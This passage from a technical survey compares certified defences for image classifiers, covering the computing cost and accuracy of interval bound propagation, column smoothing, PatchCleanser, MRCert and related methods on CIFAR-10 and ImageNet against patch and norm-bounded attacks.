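$$\frac{46{,}440}{0.00616} \approx 7.5 \text{ million images}.$$

A camera that sends 30 images a second would reach this number in about three days. If block smoothing takes equally long to train, the saving would last for only about 273,000 images, or two and a half hours at that rate.

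This calculation assumes that IBP's single pass takes no time. If it took as long as one of column smoothing's 32 passes, the break-even point would rise to about 7.8 million images. The calculation also assumes one training run per method, GPUs that cost the same, and images that arrive in large enough batches to keep the GPU busy. If each method needed ten training runs of the same length, the break-even point would rise to 75 million images.

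The largest omission from this comparison of computing time is accuracy. After 7.5 million predictions, the IBP classifier has used less computing time in total than the smoothed classifier, but it gets more than half of unaltered CIFAR-10 images wrong. Few users would accept that error rate to save 0.006 seconds per image. The comparison is more useful on MNIST, where the small IBP network matches column smoothing's accuracy and uses less computing time from the first prediction.

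If the user wants a certificate with every answer, Patch IBP needs about 1,568 passes per CIFAR-10 image, 49 times as many as column smoothing. Column smoothing then takes less compute in both training and use, so there is no break-even point, unless each pass through the IBP network is at least 49 times faster than a column smoothing pass. Chiang and colleagues consider the computation needed to check every position tolerable for evaluation, which is reasonable for a test set of 10,000 small images. For a 42 by 42 patch on a 224 by 224 image, the same check would take about 67,000 passes per image.

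The computation needed for prediction is a serious obstacle to using the original form of column smoothing at ImageNet scale. Each image takes 2.49 GPU-seconds, so keeping up with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would require 75 of these GPUs. Later versions built on vision transformers are much faster.

### When bounds are not enough

For L-infinity changes, computing IBP's own certificate takes about two passes through the network, but many published results also rely on a complete verifier, which can take longer to run than all the training. Kaulen and colleagues needed 237 hours to train and tune 300 MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, and 1,311 hours to verify ten of them.

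The average was 47 seconds per image, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. At most 4.7% of the images can have reached that limit, so a small number of hard cases probably accounts for much of the total. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give factors of 6.3 and 7.0.

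The shorter time limit cannot produce a false certificate, because an image whose check runs out of time counts as uncertified. It lowered certified accuracy slightly but left the comparison between settings almost unchanged. On Tiny ImageNet, this required a limit of 250 seconds, which cut the total time for SABR from 888 to 445 hours.

Whether the slow check is worthwhile depends on how the network was trained. It added almost nothing to the certified accuracy of the 2018 IBP networks at 8/255, but it accounts for a large part of MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255. MTL-IBP's better accuracy therefore requires much more computation for certification. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that research return to networks that can be verified with little computation.

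Complete verification is also too slow for choosing between hundreds of networks. At 131 hours each, verifying all 300 MTL-IBP versions would have taken about four and a half years on one GPU, so Kaulen and colleagues chose the finalists with faster bounds. Among the finalists for plain IBP at 8/255, the faster bounds gave the same ranking as complete verification. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation was only 0.33, where 1 means identical order, so the search may have missed some of the best networks.

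### Exact votes and sampled votes

Counting every vote usually takes less computation than sampling, because a good derandomised method labels fewer copies of each image than a sampling method does. For L1 changes, Levine and Feizi compared DSSN with sampled uniform noise on one 2080 Ti GPU. At the highest noise level, DSSN took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and the sampled method took 13.44 seconds. Both methods took about 0.13 milliseconds per copy, so the difference comes from labelling 3,091 copies instead of about 100,000.

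The computation DSSN needs grows in proportion to the noise level, while the sampled method's stays the same. At the lowest noise level tested, DSSN uses only 132 copies of the image, which should take about 0.02 seconds to process. The number of copies does not depend on image size in DSSN, but it grows with the image's width in column smoothing and with its area in block smoothing.

DSSN's speed advantage depends on the sampled method drawing 100,000 copies, but that method can draw fewer. With 1,000 copies it would take about 0.13 seconds, a third of DSSN's time at high noise. If the winning class has 90% of the vote, the smaller sample would reduce the certified L1 radius by about 8% compared with knowing the vote exactly. DSSN would still have the better noise, the margin condition and no failure probability.

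### Making sampled certificates cheaper

Gaussian smoothing against L2 changes can't compute exact vote shares for deep networks. It has to estimate them by sampling, so the number of samples largely determines how much computation it needs. The table shows how the certified radius changes with a smaller sample when the allowed failure probability is 0.001. In the middle column, 90% of the sampled copies vote for the winning class. If the true share were known to be exactly 90%, the radius would be $1.28\sigma$.

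| Samples | Radius with 90% of the vote | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.11σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 1.23σ | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 1.26σ | 3.8σ |

When the top class gets 90% of the vote, the loss in radius is about 13% with 1,000 samples, 4% with 10,000 and 1.3% with 100,000. The loss shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 samples adds less than 3% to the radius at 90% of the vote, but it raises the maximum radius by almost a fifth for images with a nearly unanimous vote.

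Using fewer samples shrinks the certified radius, but the failure probability stays at 0.001 because the confidence bound loosens to compensate. Better statistical methods can enlarge the radius without more samples. Matching the gain Delattre and colleagues got from grouping the classes would otherwise take nearly 1.8 times as many samples.

The methods in *RRISE* that stop sampling early keep the guarantee only if their statistics account for the repeated checks. Suppose a method computes a confidence bound after every 10,000 copies, up to ten times, and stops once the radius is large enough. If each bound can fail with probability 0.001, the certificate can fail with probability up to 0.01. Dividing the allowed failure probability among the ten checks keeps the total within 0.001 but makes the bounds slightly looser. Stopping early to abstain is always safe because no certificate is issued.

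*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reduces the computation needed to obtain a radius nearly tenfold, but that radius is not guaranteed unless a proof limits the error of the method's approximation. Drawing more samples would not provide the guarantee. The method can also reduce training computation because it needs no training on noisy images.

Training a small network to predict the radius that full sampling would give could reduce computation further. One pass could then replace 100,000, but the prediction would not certify anything about the image, however accurate it was on average. The predictions could still be used to choose which images get the full procedure. If 30% of images clearly had no chance of a useful radius, skipping them would save 30% of the sampling time, and the certificates for the others would keep their original guarantee.

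## Patch certificates on ImageNet

In 2020, Levine and Feizi tested column smoothing on ImageNet against patches of 42 by 42 pixels. With a ResNet-50 base classifier, column smoothing had a certified accuracy of 13.9% and a clean accuracy of 44.6%. They had no patch IBP result to compare with, because Chiang and colleagues, who developed patch IBP, had not trained on ImageNet and thought the method unlikely to scale to it.

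### Why so few images got a certificate

Each copy of the image kept a band 25 pixels wide, so a patch 42 pixels wide could touch $42+25-1=66$ bands, and the winning class needed a lead of twice that, or 132 votes. For an image 224 pixels wide, which has 224 bands, this lead is 59% of the number of bands. If each band casts one vote and all the losing votes go to a single rival, the winner needs 178 votes.

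Levine and Feizi do not state the width of their images. ResNet-50 normally takes images 224 pixels wide, and later tests of column smoothing used that width. Levine and Feizi mention a width of 299 pixels for an earlier attack with a patch of this size. At 299 pixels, the lead would be 44% of the votes.

The required lead explains only part of the low figure on ImageNet. The winning class needed a similar lead on CIFAR-10, half the votes, yet column smoothing certified 69% of the images it classified correctly there, compared with 31% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the base classifier has to choose among 1,000 classes instead of ten, using a 25-pixel band that shows about a ninth of the image.

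The network was also poorly trained for the task. Salman and colleagues found that ResNets overfit badly to images with most pixels hidden. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50, stopped training earlier and used bands 19 pixels wide. This version's certified accuracy against 32 by 32 patches was 18.3%, compared with 14.0% for the original, and its clean accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 44.4%.

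### Transformers as base classifiers

Salman and colleagues then replaced the ResNet with a *vision transformer*, which cuts the picture into square tiles and turns each tile into a *token*, a list of numbers that also records the tile's position. In every layer, each token can take in information from every other token. A convolutional network such as ResNet combines only neighbouring pixels in each layer, so information from the top of a narrow band needs many layers to reach the bottom, and most of the pixels the network processes on the way are blank.

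With the band width fixed at 19, a small transformer (ViT-S) had a certified accuracy of 31.6% against 32 by 32 patches, 13 points more than a ResNet-50 of similar size. Its clean accuracy was also 12 points higher than the ResNet-50's. A larger transformer, ViT-B, reached 38.3% certified and 69.3% clean accuracy.

Some of the 13-point gap comes from the choice of band width. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested the ResNet-50 with bands 37 pixels wide, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%, about six points below the small transformer's accuracy at its best width. The transformer hardly benefited from wider bands in training. Changing the network therefore accounts for less than half of the original gap.

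A transformer can also skip the hidden parts of the picture. With the usual tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 picture has 196 tokens. A band 19 pixels wide touches two or three columns of tiles, which hold 28 or 42 tokens. The method saves computation by dropping the other tokens before the first layer. The remaining tokens keep the information about their position in the picture. Accuracy was almost the same with and without this step, so the better recognition comes from the way transformers combine information.

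Salman and colleagues timed each version on 1,024 images with an A100 GPU. Column smoothing took 149.5 seconds with the ResNet-50, 14.0 with ViT-S and 31.5 with ViT-B, which has more than three times as many parameters as the ResNet.

On ImageNet, unlike on CIFAR-10, widening the bands at prediction time raises clean accuracy with almost no loss of certified accuracy. Widening them from 19 to 37 pixels, without retraining ViT-B, raised clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2%, while certified accuracy against 32 by 32 patches stayed at 38%. The lead required for certification grew from 100 votes to 136, but the wider bands increased agreement among the votes enough to offset this.

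The size of the patch matters more than the width of the band. At a band width of 25, ViT-B had a clean accuracy of 71.1% and certified 44.0% of images against patches covering 1% of the image (about 23 pixels on a side), 38.8% at 2% (about 32 pixels) and 34.8% at 3% (about 39 pixels).

Smoothing lowers the ViT-B's clean accuracy by more than eight points, from 81.8% to 73.2%. Salman and colleagues describe the smoothed accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary networks, and it is only three points below that of an unprotected ResNet-50.

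### Using fewer bands

The second way to save computation is to evaluate only every tenth band, for example, instead of all 224. If the bands start $t$ pixels apart, an $m$ by $m$ patch touches at most

$$T = \left\lceil \frac{m+s-1}{t} \right\rceil$$

bands of width $s$. The formula printed in the paper has the stride where the band width belongs, apparently by mistake. Only the corrected version fits the results at stride 10 and width 19, where certified accuracy is 36.9% for both 23-pixel and 32-pixel patches. Both sizes touch five bands by the corrected formula.

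With ViT-B and a stride of 10, clean accuracy was 68.3%, one point lower than with all the bands. Classifying the 1,024 images took 3.2 seconds, about five times as long as with an ordinary ResNet-50. One A100 could therefore process over 300 images a second, whereas the 2020 version needed 2.49 GPU-seconds per image on an older GPU.

The 36.9% may be slightly too high, because the formula assumes that the stride divides the image width evenly, and 10 does not divide 224. If the bands start at columns 0, 10, 20, ..., 220 and wrap around the edge, the last start is four columns from the first, and a 32-pixel patch starting at column 14 touches six bands. The reported certified accuracy for patches that touch six bands is 31.4%. A stride of 8 would avoid the problem because it divides 224.

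### Masking in two rounds

*PatchCleanser* masks a small part of the image at a time and leaves the rest visible, the opposite of derandomised smoothing. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the patch completely.

To guarantee this, the masks have to overlap. If neighbouring masks start $t$ pixels apart and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, each mask must be at least $p+t-1$ pixels wide. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image, the standard setting uses a six by six grid of masks, each 64 by 64 pixels and starting 33 pixels from the next.

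The difficulty is to know which of the 36 masks has covered the patch. The attacker may control the predictions for all the others, so a majority vote would be useless. PatchCleanser solves this with a second round of masks:

1. Classify the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classify again. If all these predictions match the first one, return that class.
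3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority class from the first round.

Suppose an attacked picture of a dog gives "cat" under 31 masks, "fox" under four and "dog" under the one that covers the patch. For each "fox" mask, one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the prediction to "dog", so the method rejects "fox". The "dog" mask already hides the patch, and every second mask gives "dog" again, so the method returns "dog".

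This works whenever the network classifies the unaltered picture correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs of identical masks. The certificate is a check of exactly this condition. If the condition holds, the three steps can't return a wrong class:

- The first-round predictions cannot all be wrong, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right class.
- A wrong minority prediction cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch.
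- If the majority is wrong, the mask that covers the patch is in the minority and passes the second round, so the method never falls back on the majority.

Like the vote over all bands, this certificate involves no sampling and is deterministic.

### Why masking keeps clean accuracy high

Each 64 by 64 mask leaves 92% of the picture visible to the network, compared with 8% under column smoothing with 19-pixel bands. On an unaltered picture, the masked predictions usually agree, and the method returns the same class as the unprotected network. A ViT-B had a clean accuracy of 83.9% with the method and 84.8% without it.

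With a transformer, PatchCleanser reached a certified accuracy of 66.4% against patches covering 1% of the picture, 62.1% at 2% and 59.0% at 3%. One wrong prediction under any pair of masks loses the certificate, which sounds stricter than a vote, but each pair leaves at least 84% of the picture visible. The gain does not depend on transformers. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser certified 53.0% of images at 2%, about twice as many as the best column-smoothed ResNet-50. Its ResNet was better trained, however, so the method may not account for all of the difference.

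The 36 masks have 666 distinct combinations of one or two, so a certificate takes 666 passes. Predictions on unaltered pictures often need only the first 36 passes, but an attacked picture triggers the second round, which can require up to 666. Classifying pictures one at a time took 0.67 seconds each on average, compared with 4.74 for the original column smoothing. Using fewer, larger masks is faster but hides more of the picture. The fastest setting took 0.08 seconds and lowered certified accuracy at 2% to 44.3%, while clean accuracy was still 82.7%.

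Masking can also certify images against larger patches. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of images against 64 by 64 patches and 20.5% against 112 by 112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image. The original column smoothing certified none against 96 by 96 patches.

However, the masks have to fit the attack. The method needs masks for six shapes to certify against any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, from a thin line to a square. In a test on 500 images, this lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% for squares alone to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two separate patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%.

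If the patch is larger than the defender assumed, the proof no longer applies. Overestimating the size is safer and lowers certified accuracy only gradually. Yang and colleagues instead try to estimate the size from the attacked image, starting with large masks and shrinking them until none gives consistent predictions. Their method assumes that each pixel of the patch is enough to mislead the network. An attacker doesn't have to design the patch that way, so the estimate can't provide a certificate against every patch.

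*PatchCleanser* has remained the reference point for later work. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) looks for better ways to train the classifier it uses. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which certifies classifiers that assign several labels to an image, still calls it the best certified patch defence for single-label classifiers.

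### Recovering the label or detecting the attack

Column smoothing and PatchCleanser guarantee *recovery*, which means that the classifier returns the right class despite the patch. Other methods guarantee only *detection*, which means that any patch on a certified image either leaves the prediction correct or raises an alert.

Detection has a weaker sufficient condition, which is that the network classifies the unaltered image correctly under each mask applied alone. If a patch then changes the prediction, the mask that covers the patch restores the correct class, and the disagreement triggers an alert. The method doesn't have to determine which prediction is correct, so it doesn't need a second round of masking.

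Detection methods therefore have higher certified accuracy, but their guarantee is weaker. *Minority Reports*, a detection method from 2020, had a certified accuracy of 74.3% against patches covering 2% of each ImageNet picture when *PatchCleanser* tested it with the same masks. At a setting where its clean accuracy was about 84%, its certified accuracy was around 60%, close to PatchCleanser's. An attacker can also make a detection method raise an alert on every picture. That may be acceptable if a person can take over, but not in a driverless car that has to keep going.

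The distinction matters for a recent result that seems to beat PatchCleanser by a wide margin. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports recovery with a single round of masks, with 75.5% certified accuracy and 84.5% clean accuracy for 2% patches. The method places the masks so that at least $k$ of them cover any possible patch, with $k = 6$ in the main experiments. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly $k$ times, the method returns that class.

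An attacker could apparently fake this signal. For example, the six masks that cover the patch all give "dog", but the patch may influence every other prediction. If it makes one of them "dog", six "cat" and the rest "fox", then "cat" is the class that appears exactly six times. *CertMask* proves how many masks are needed to cover every patch, but does not prove that the rule for choosing the class is safe. Without such a proof, its 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. The 75.5% is close to the detection figure for *Minority Reports*, which suggests it measures something similar.

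The single round does not obviously take less computation either. Lyu and colleagues compare how computation grows with the number of masks, which is linearly for their method and quadratically for PatchCleanser. But their masks for a 32-pixel patch measure 48 by 48 pixels, and by their formula, six-fold coverage of a 224 by 224 image takes $42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$ masks, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666 passes.

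### Faster masks and better votes

*PatchCURE* (2023) applies the same two rounds of masks inside the network instead of to the picture. It splits the network into two parts. Each value in the first part depends on only a small region of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a limited group of values. The first part runs once per picture. The masks then hide groups of its output values, so only the second part runs again for each mask. Moving the split towards the end of the network saves more computation but lowers accuracy.

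*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCURE with the split in the middle of a twelve-layer transformer. Against 32 by 32 patches, clean accuracy was 81.4% and certified accuracy was 53.4%, about nine points below PatchCleanser's. Against 16 by 16 patches, clean accuracy was 81.6% and certified accuracy was 63.5%.

Voting methods have improved less since 2021. ViP, which Li, Zhang and Xie published in 2022, uses vision transformers for both recovery and detection. Its recovery version certifies 41.4% of images against 32 by 32 patches, with a clean accuracy of 70.8%. CrossCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, compares the predictions of different recovery methods to detect attacks. Its voting component, which they use as a baseline, certifies 41.2% of images, with a clean accuracy of 71.4%. Both methods beat the smoothed ViT-B with 19-pixel bands by about three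 points on certified accuracy and one or two points on clean accuracy. CrossCert starts from a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which may help it recognise narrow bands.

### Certifying a picture that may already contain a patch

All the certified accuracies so far come from unaltered test images. They estimate how often the classifier would withstand an attack, but a user cannot tell from them whether the answer for a particular incoming picture is safe. *MRCert* addresses this problem, assuming that the picture is either unaltered or contains a single patch.

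Suppose the defender can prove that no single patch, placed anywhere on the incoming image, would change the classifier's answer. If an attacker has already added a patch, the original image differs from the incoming one only within that patch, so the classifier must give both the same answer. The certificate therefore shows that the attack did not change the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

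Voting can provide such certificates, but the original image needs a much larger lead. A patch can reduce the lead by $2T$ votes, and the patched image still needs a lead of at least $2T$, so the original needs $4T$, apart from ties. With 19-pixel bands, $4T$ is 136 of 224 votes for a 16-pixel patch and 200 for a 32-pixel one. Zhou and colleagues call an image *round-trip certified* if it and all its patched versions get certificates. With CrossCert's vote, 30.5% of images were round-trip certified for 16-pixel patches and 12.1% for 32-pixel ones.

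When a patch has fooled the underlying network on a certified image, PatchCleanser and PatchCURE still return the right class but cannot prove to the user that it is right. Their condition requires the network to make the same prediction with and without masks. The mask that covers the patch restores the original class, which differs from the unmasked prediction, so the check always fails.

MRCert adds more masks. If the predictions under every pair of masks match the unmasked prediction, it returns that class. Otherwise, it looks for a mask whose prediction stays the same when any two further masks are added, and returns that prediction. It certifies a patched image only if the prediction under one mask stays the same when any three further masks are added. An image is round-trip certified if the network gives the right class under every combination of four masks.

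Zhou and colleagues used the same transformer for MRCert and PatchCURE. MRCert's clean accuracy was 81.3%. It round-trip certified 38.7% of images for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches, which is 8.2 and 3.5 points more than CrossCert's vote. But the extra masks make ordinary certificates harder to obtain. Against 32-pixel patches, MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy was 39.5%, about 14 points below PatchCURE's and slightly below CrossCert's.

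They also attacked 500 ImageNet pictures. With 32-pixel patches, the unprotected network got every picture wrong. PatchCURE returned the right class for 62.2% of them but certified none, while MRCert was right on 49.0% and certified 24.8%. PatchCURE is the better choice for a user who only wants the most correct answers. MRCert is useful if the user can treat uncertified pictures differently, for example by sending them to a person. The attack targeted the underlying network, not the defences, so accuracy could be lower under an attack designed for them.

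Even with the additional masks, MRCert took 34 hours to certify the whole ImageNet validation set on one GPU, less than the published times of 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser and 41 hours for CrossCert.

### Results for recovery

The table lists only recovery methods. It leaves out CertMask because CertMask's decision rule lacks a proof. A 32 by 32 patch covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image.

| Method | Year | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Passes per image |
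|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing, ResNet-50 | 2020 | 42 by 42 | 44.6% | 13.9% | 224 |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B, width 19 | 2021 | 32 by 32 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 224 |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B, width 37 | 2021 | 32 by 32 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 224 |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B, width 19, every tenth band | 2021 | 32 by 32 | 68.3% | 36.9%, or 31.4% if six bands count as touched | 23 |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B | 2021 | 32 by 32 | 83.9% | 62.1% | 36 to 666; 666 for a certificate |
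| ViP | 2022 | 32 by 32 | 70.8% | 41.4% | not stated |
| PatchCURE | 2023 | 16 by 16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | 1 through the first part, then 1 through the second part per mask or pair |
| PatchCURE | 2023 | 32 by 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | the same |
| CrossCert, voting component | 2024 | 16 by 16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | up to 224 |
| CrossCert, voting component | 2024 | 32 by 32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | up to 224 |
| MRCert | 2026 | 16 by 16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | as PatchCURE, with up to four masks at once |
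| MRCert | 2026 | 32 by 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | the same |

The 2020 figures come from 1,000 test images, so their certified accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. The methods in the table also use different networks and pretraining, so differences of two or three points between them mean little. PatchCleanser beats the best voting method by about 21 points of certified accuracy and more than 10 of clean accuracy, which is far too much to explain by sampling error or by differences in networks and pretraining.

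None of these ImageNet comparisons includes an interval-based method. *PatchCleanser* lists patch IBP as "computationally infeasible" on ImageNet and even on ImageNette, a ten-class subset with images of the same size. Five years later, all the baselines in *MRCert* use voting or masking.

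## Norm-bounded certificates on ImageNet

Several methods give deterministic certificates on ImageNet against norm-bounded changes, but each uses a different norm, so their radii cannot be compared directly. IBP certifies against L-infinity changes, typically with a radius of 1/255. Splitting noise certifies against L1 changes, typically with a radius of 4, and networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant certify against L2 changes, typically with a radius of 1.

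### Converting between norms

For any change $\delta$ to an image made of $d$ numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

An L-infinity attacker can change all $d$ input values at once, so an L1 certificate of radius 4 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only $4/d$. That is 0.33/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.007/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image. Conversely, an L1 attacker can put the whole change into a single input value, so an L-infinity radius of 2/255 guarantees an L1 radius of only 0.008.

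The table gives the guaranteed radii for a 224 by 224 colour image, where $d$ is 150,528 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388.

| Certificate | L1 radius | L2 radius | L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, radius 4 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.007/255 |
| L2, radius 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.66/255 |
| L2, radius 36/255 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09/255 |
| L-infinity, radius 1/255 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1/255 |

If the attacker must supply an ordinary 8-bit image file, pixel values can change only by multiples of 1/255. The L2 radius in the first row then rises to 0.125, but an L-infinity radius below 1/255 covers no altered images, because even the smallest possible change exceeds it.

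The meaning of a radius also depends on image size. An L2 attacker with radius 1 can change every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 4.6/255, but every number in a 224 by 224 image by only 0.66/255. An L1 attacker with radius 4 can change a third of the numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 each, but only 0.7% of the numbers in the larger image.

### Why smoothing is weak against L-infinity changes

Smoothing adds separate noise to each pixel value, and this noise largely averages out when a classifier combines many values. The small changes in an L-infinity attack do not average out, because the attacker chooses the direction of each one.

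Suppose the base classifier adds up the $d$ numbers in the image, each with a plus or minus sign, and the attacker moves every number by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum. The sum rises by $d\epsilon$, while Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives it a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of the two, $\epsilon\sqrt{d}/\sigma$, grows with the size of the image. This kind of classifier is the worst case in the Gaussian proof, so the certificate has to allow for it.

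The next table shows the effect of moving every number by one brightness step when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the winning class has 99% of the vote before the attack.

| Colour image | L2 size of the attack | Winner's guaranteed share after it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 64 by 64 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 224 by 224 | 1.52 | 24% |

More noise would help, and a larger image can tolerate more of it. Enlarging a 64 by 64 image to 224 by 224 by repeating its pixels lets a classifier average the copies of each pixel and cope with 3.5 times as much noise, which exactly offsets the growth of $\sqrt{d}$. Real photographs also gain detail at higher resolution, so the offset is probably only partial for a classifier that needs the detail. Even a full offset would only restore the L-infinity radius to its value for the small image.

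Splitting noise has the same difficulty. To certify a change of one brightness step to every colour value in a 224 by 224 image, the classifier would have to give the same label to about 301,000 noisy copies of the image, each with information about only about 128 of those values.

IBP does not have this particular problem. In a convolutional network, each first-layer unit takes input from a small window, and the width of the unit's range depends on the weights applied to that window and on $\epsilon$, not on the rest of the image.

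### IBP on downscaled ImageNet

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues applied IBP to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using images downscaled to 64 by 64 pixels. Their WideResNet had 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden units, nearly eight times as many hidden units as their largest CIFAR-10 network. They trained the same architecture in three ways and tested it on 10,000 validation images at an L-infinity radius of 1/255.

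| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% error, or 51.16% correct | 0.00% | – |
| Adversarial | 48.48% | 29.97% | – |
| IBP | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

The certified accuracy of 6.13% is far above the 0.1% from always predicting the same class, but it is still poor. The main cause is training, which reduced clean accuracy by 35 percentage points. IBP's loose bounds explain little of the result, because even if every image that survived the attack were robust, tighter bounds could add at most three points.

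Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than three points, and the network withstood the attack on 30% of the images. Resisting changes of 1/255, at least from this attack, therefore seems compatible with nearly normal accuracy. Making the resistance provable by interval arithmetic lowered accuracy much more.

The tighter CROWN-IBP method has a further difficulty with many classes because it bounds the true class's lead over each rival separately. This requires nine bounds per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. In 2020, Xu and colleagues introduced *loss fusion*, which bounds the training loss directly instead. Loss fusion can lower accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because CROWN-IBP generally performed better without it.

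### Tiny ImageNet and the effect of tuning

Tiny ImageNet has images the same size as downscaled ImageNet's, but only 200 classes. Kaulen and colleagues used it to test how much newer methods and better tuning have improved IBP training at a radius of 1/255. The table compares their results with earlier ones, including those of CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that searched a grid of settings for each method. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

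| Method | Earlier paper | CTBench | Retuned for higher clean accuracy | Retuned for higher certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 34.24% / 20.79% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62% / 17.93% | 28.44% / 22.14% | 32.38% / 20.71% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.80% / 30.45% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

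SABR gained the most from retuning. Its clean accuracy rose by almost 12 points over the originally published result, and its certified accuracy rose by more than 8. In CTBench, its certified accuracy was nearly 7 points below MTL-IBP's, but after retuning the gap was less than 2. Much of the apparent difference between the methods therefore came from their settings. Kaulen and colleagues found that increasing $\epsilon$ over a shorter period helped SABR on this dataset. MTL-IBP gained mainly from a smaller weight on the interval loss and from rescaled training radii.

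Plain IBP improved too, but its best certified accuracy is still 9 points below MTL-IBP's. This resembles the newer methods' clear lead on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, not the near tie at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues' 2018 figure for plain IBP therefore probably understates what interval-based training could now achieve on 1,000 classes.

Like the CIFAR-10 figures, these are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using the test images. They did not measure how large this effect is on Tiny ImageNet.

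The pictures in this 2026 comparison have only a twelfth as many pixels as a standard ImageNet picture. For L-infinity changes, accuracy is a more likely obstacle to using full-size pictures than computation, because computing interval bounds takes only about two passes through the network. Recognising 1,000 classes in detailed pictures usually takes a deep network, and every extra layer multiplies the slack in the bounds that training has to remove.

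### Splitting noise at full resolution

DSSN, the deterministic method with splitting noise, works on ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50. Levine and Feizi trained one for 30 epochs at each of three noise levels and certified 500 images. DSSN needs no more copies on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The table follows from the method's formulas, assuming 224 by 224 colour images.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Copies per image | Largest possible L1 radius | Numbers per copy that carry information |
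|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 441 | 0.86 | about 87,000 |
| 2.0 | 1,766 | 3.46 | about 21,700 |
| 3.5 | 3,091 | 6.06 | about 12,400 |

At every noise level, a copy of an ImageNet image contains about 49 times as many numbers as a copy of a CIFAR-10 image. The L1 guarantee is the same for both, so higher resolution helps the base classifier without weakening the certificate. However, an L1 change of a given size affects a smaller share of the larger image.

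Levine and Feizi plotted their ImageNet results as curves of certified accuracy against radius. DSSN beat sampled uniform noise in every setting they tested, with and without stability training. Stability training had raised certified accuracy at large radii on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it seemed to reduce DSSN's clean accuracy, especially at high noise.

Exact counting contributed less to the improvement than it did on CIFAR-10, particularly at high noise. This is surprising because losing votes can spread over more classes on ImageNet, which should favour the margin condition. Perhaps most losing votes go to one similar class, such as another breed of dog. The rest of DSSN's advantage comes from its noise. In sample pictures at the highest noise level, objects were somewhat easier to make out under DSSN's noise than under uniform noise.

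Raising the noise level again reduces the lead needed for a certificate but makes the individual copies harder to recognise. A certificate at radius 2 requires the winning class to lead by 58% of the votes when $\sigma$ is 2.0, but only 33% when $\sigma$ is 3.5.

Levine and Feizi also tested their extension to fractional norms on 500 ImageNet images. With $p = 1/2$, one model certified many images up to a radius close to 80 and kept a clean accuracy above 50%. A radius of 80 covers attacks that replace eight channel values completely or move 142 by one brightness step each. The corresponding L1 guarantee is only 0.56, because an L1 attacker can spread the change over many values.

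At its highest setting, this method can certify a radius of at most 81, so a certificate at 80 requires a lead of more than 99% of the 18,000 votes. Such agreement was rare on CIFAR-10, where the method certified 5% of images at this radius, or 16% with stability training. ImageNet's higher resolution probably helps here too. At this setting, each copy contains information about roughly 8,400 pixel values of an ImageNet image, compared with 170 for a CIFAR-10 image.

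### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Levine and Feizi left deterministic L2 certificates at ImageNet scale as an open problem. Researchers have since obtained them without smoothing, by limiting how much a change in the input can change the network's output.

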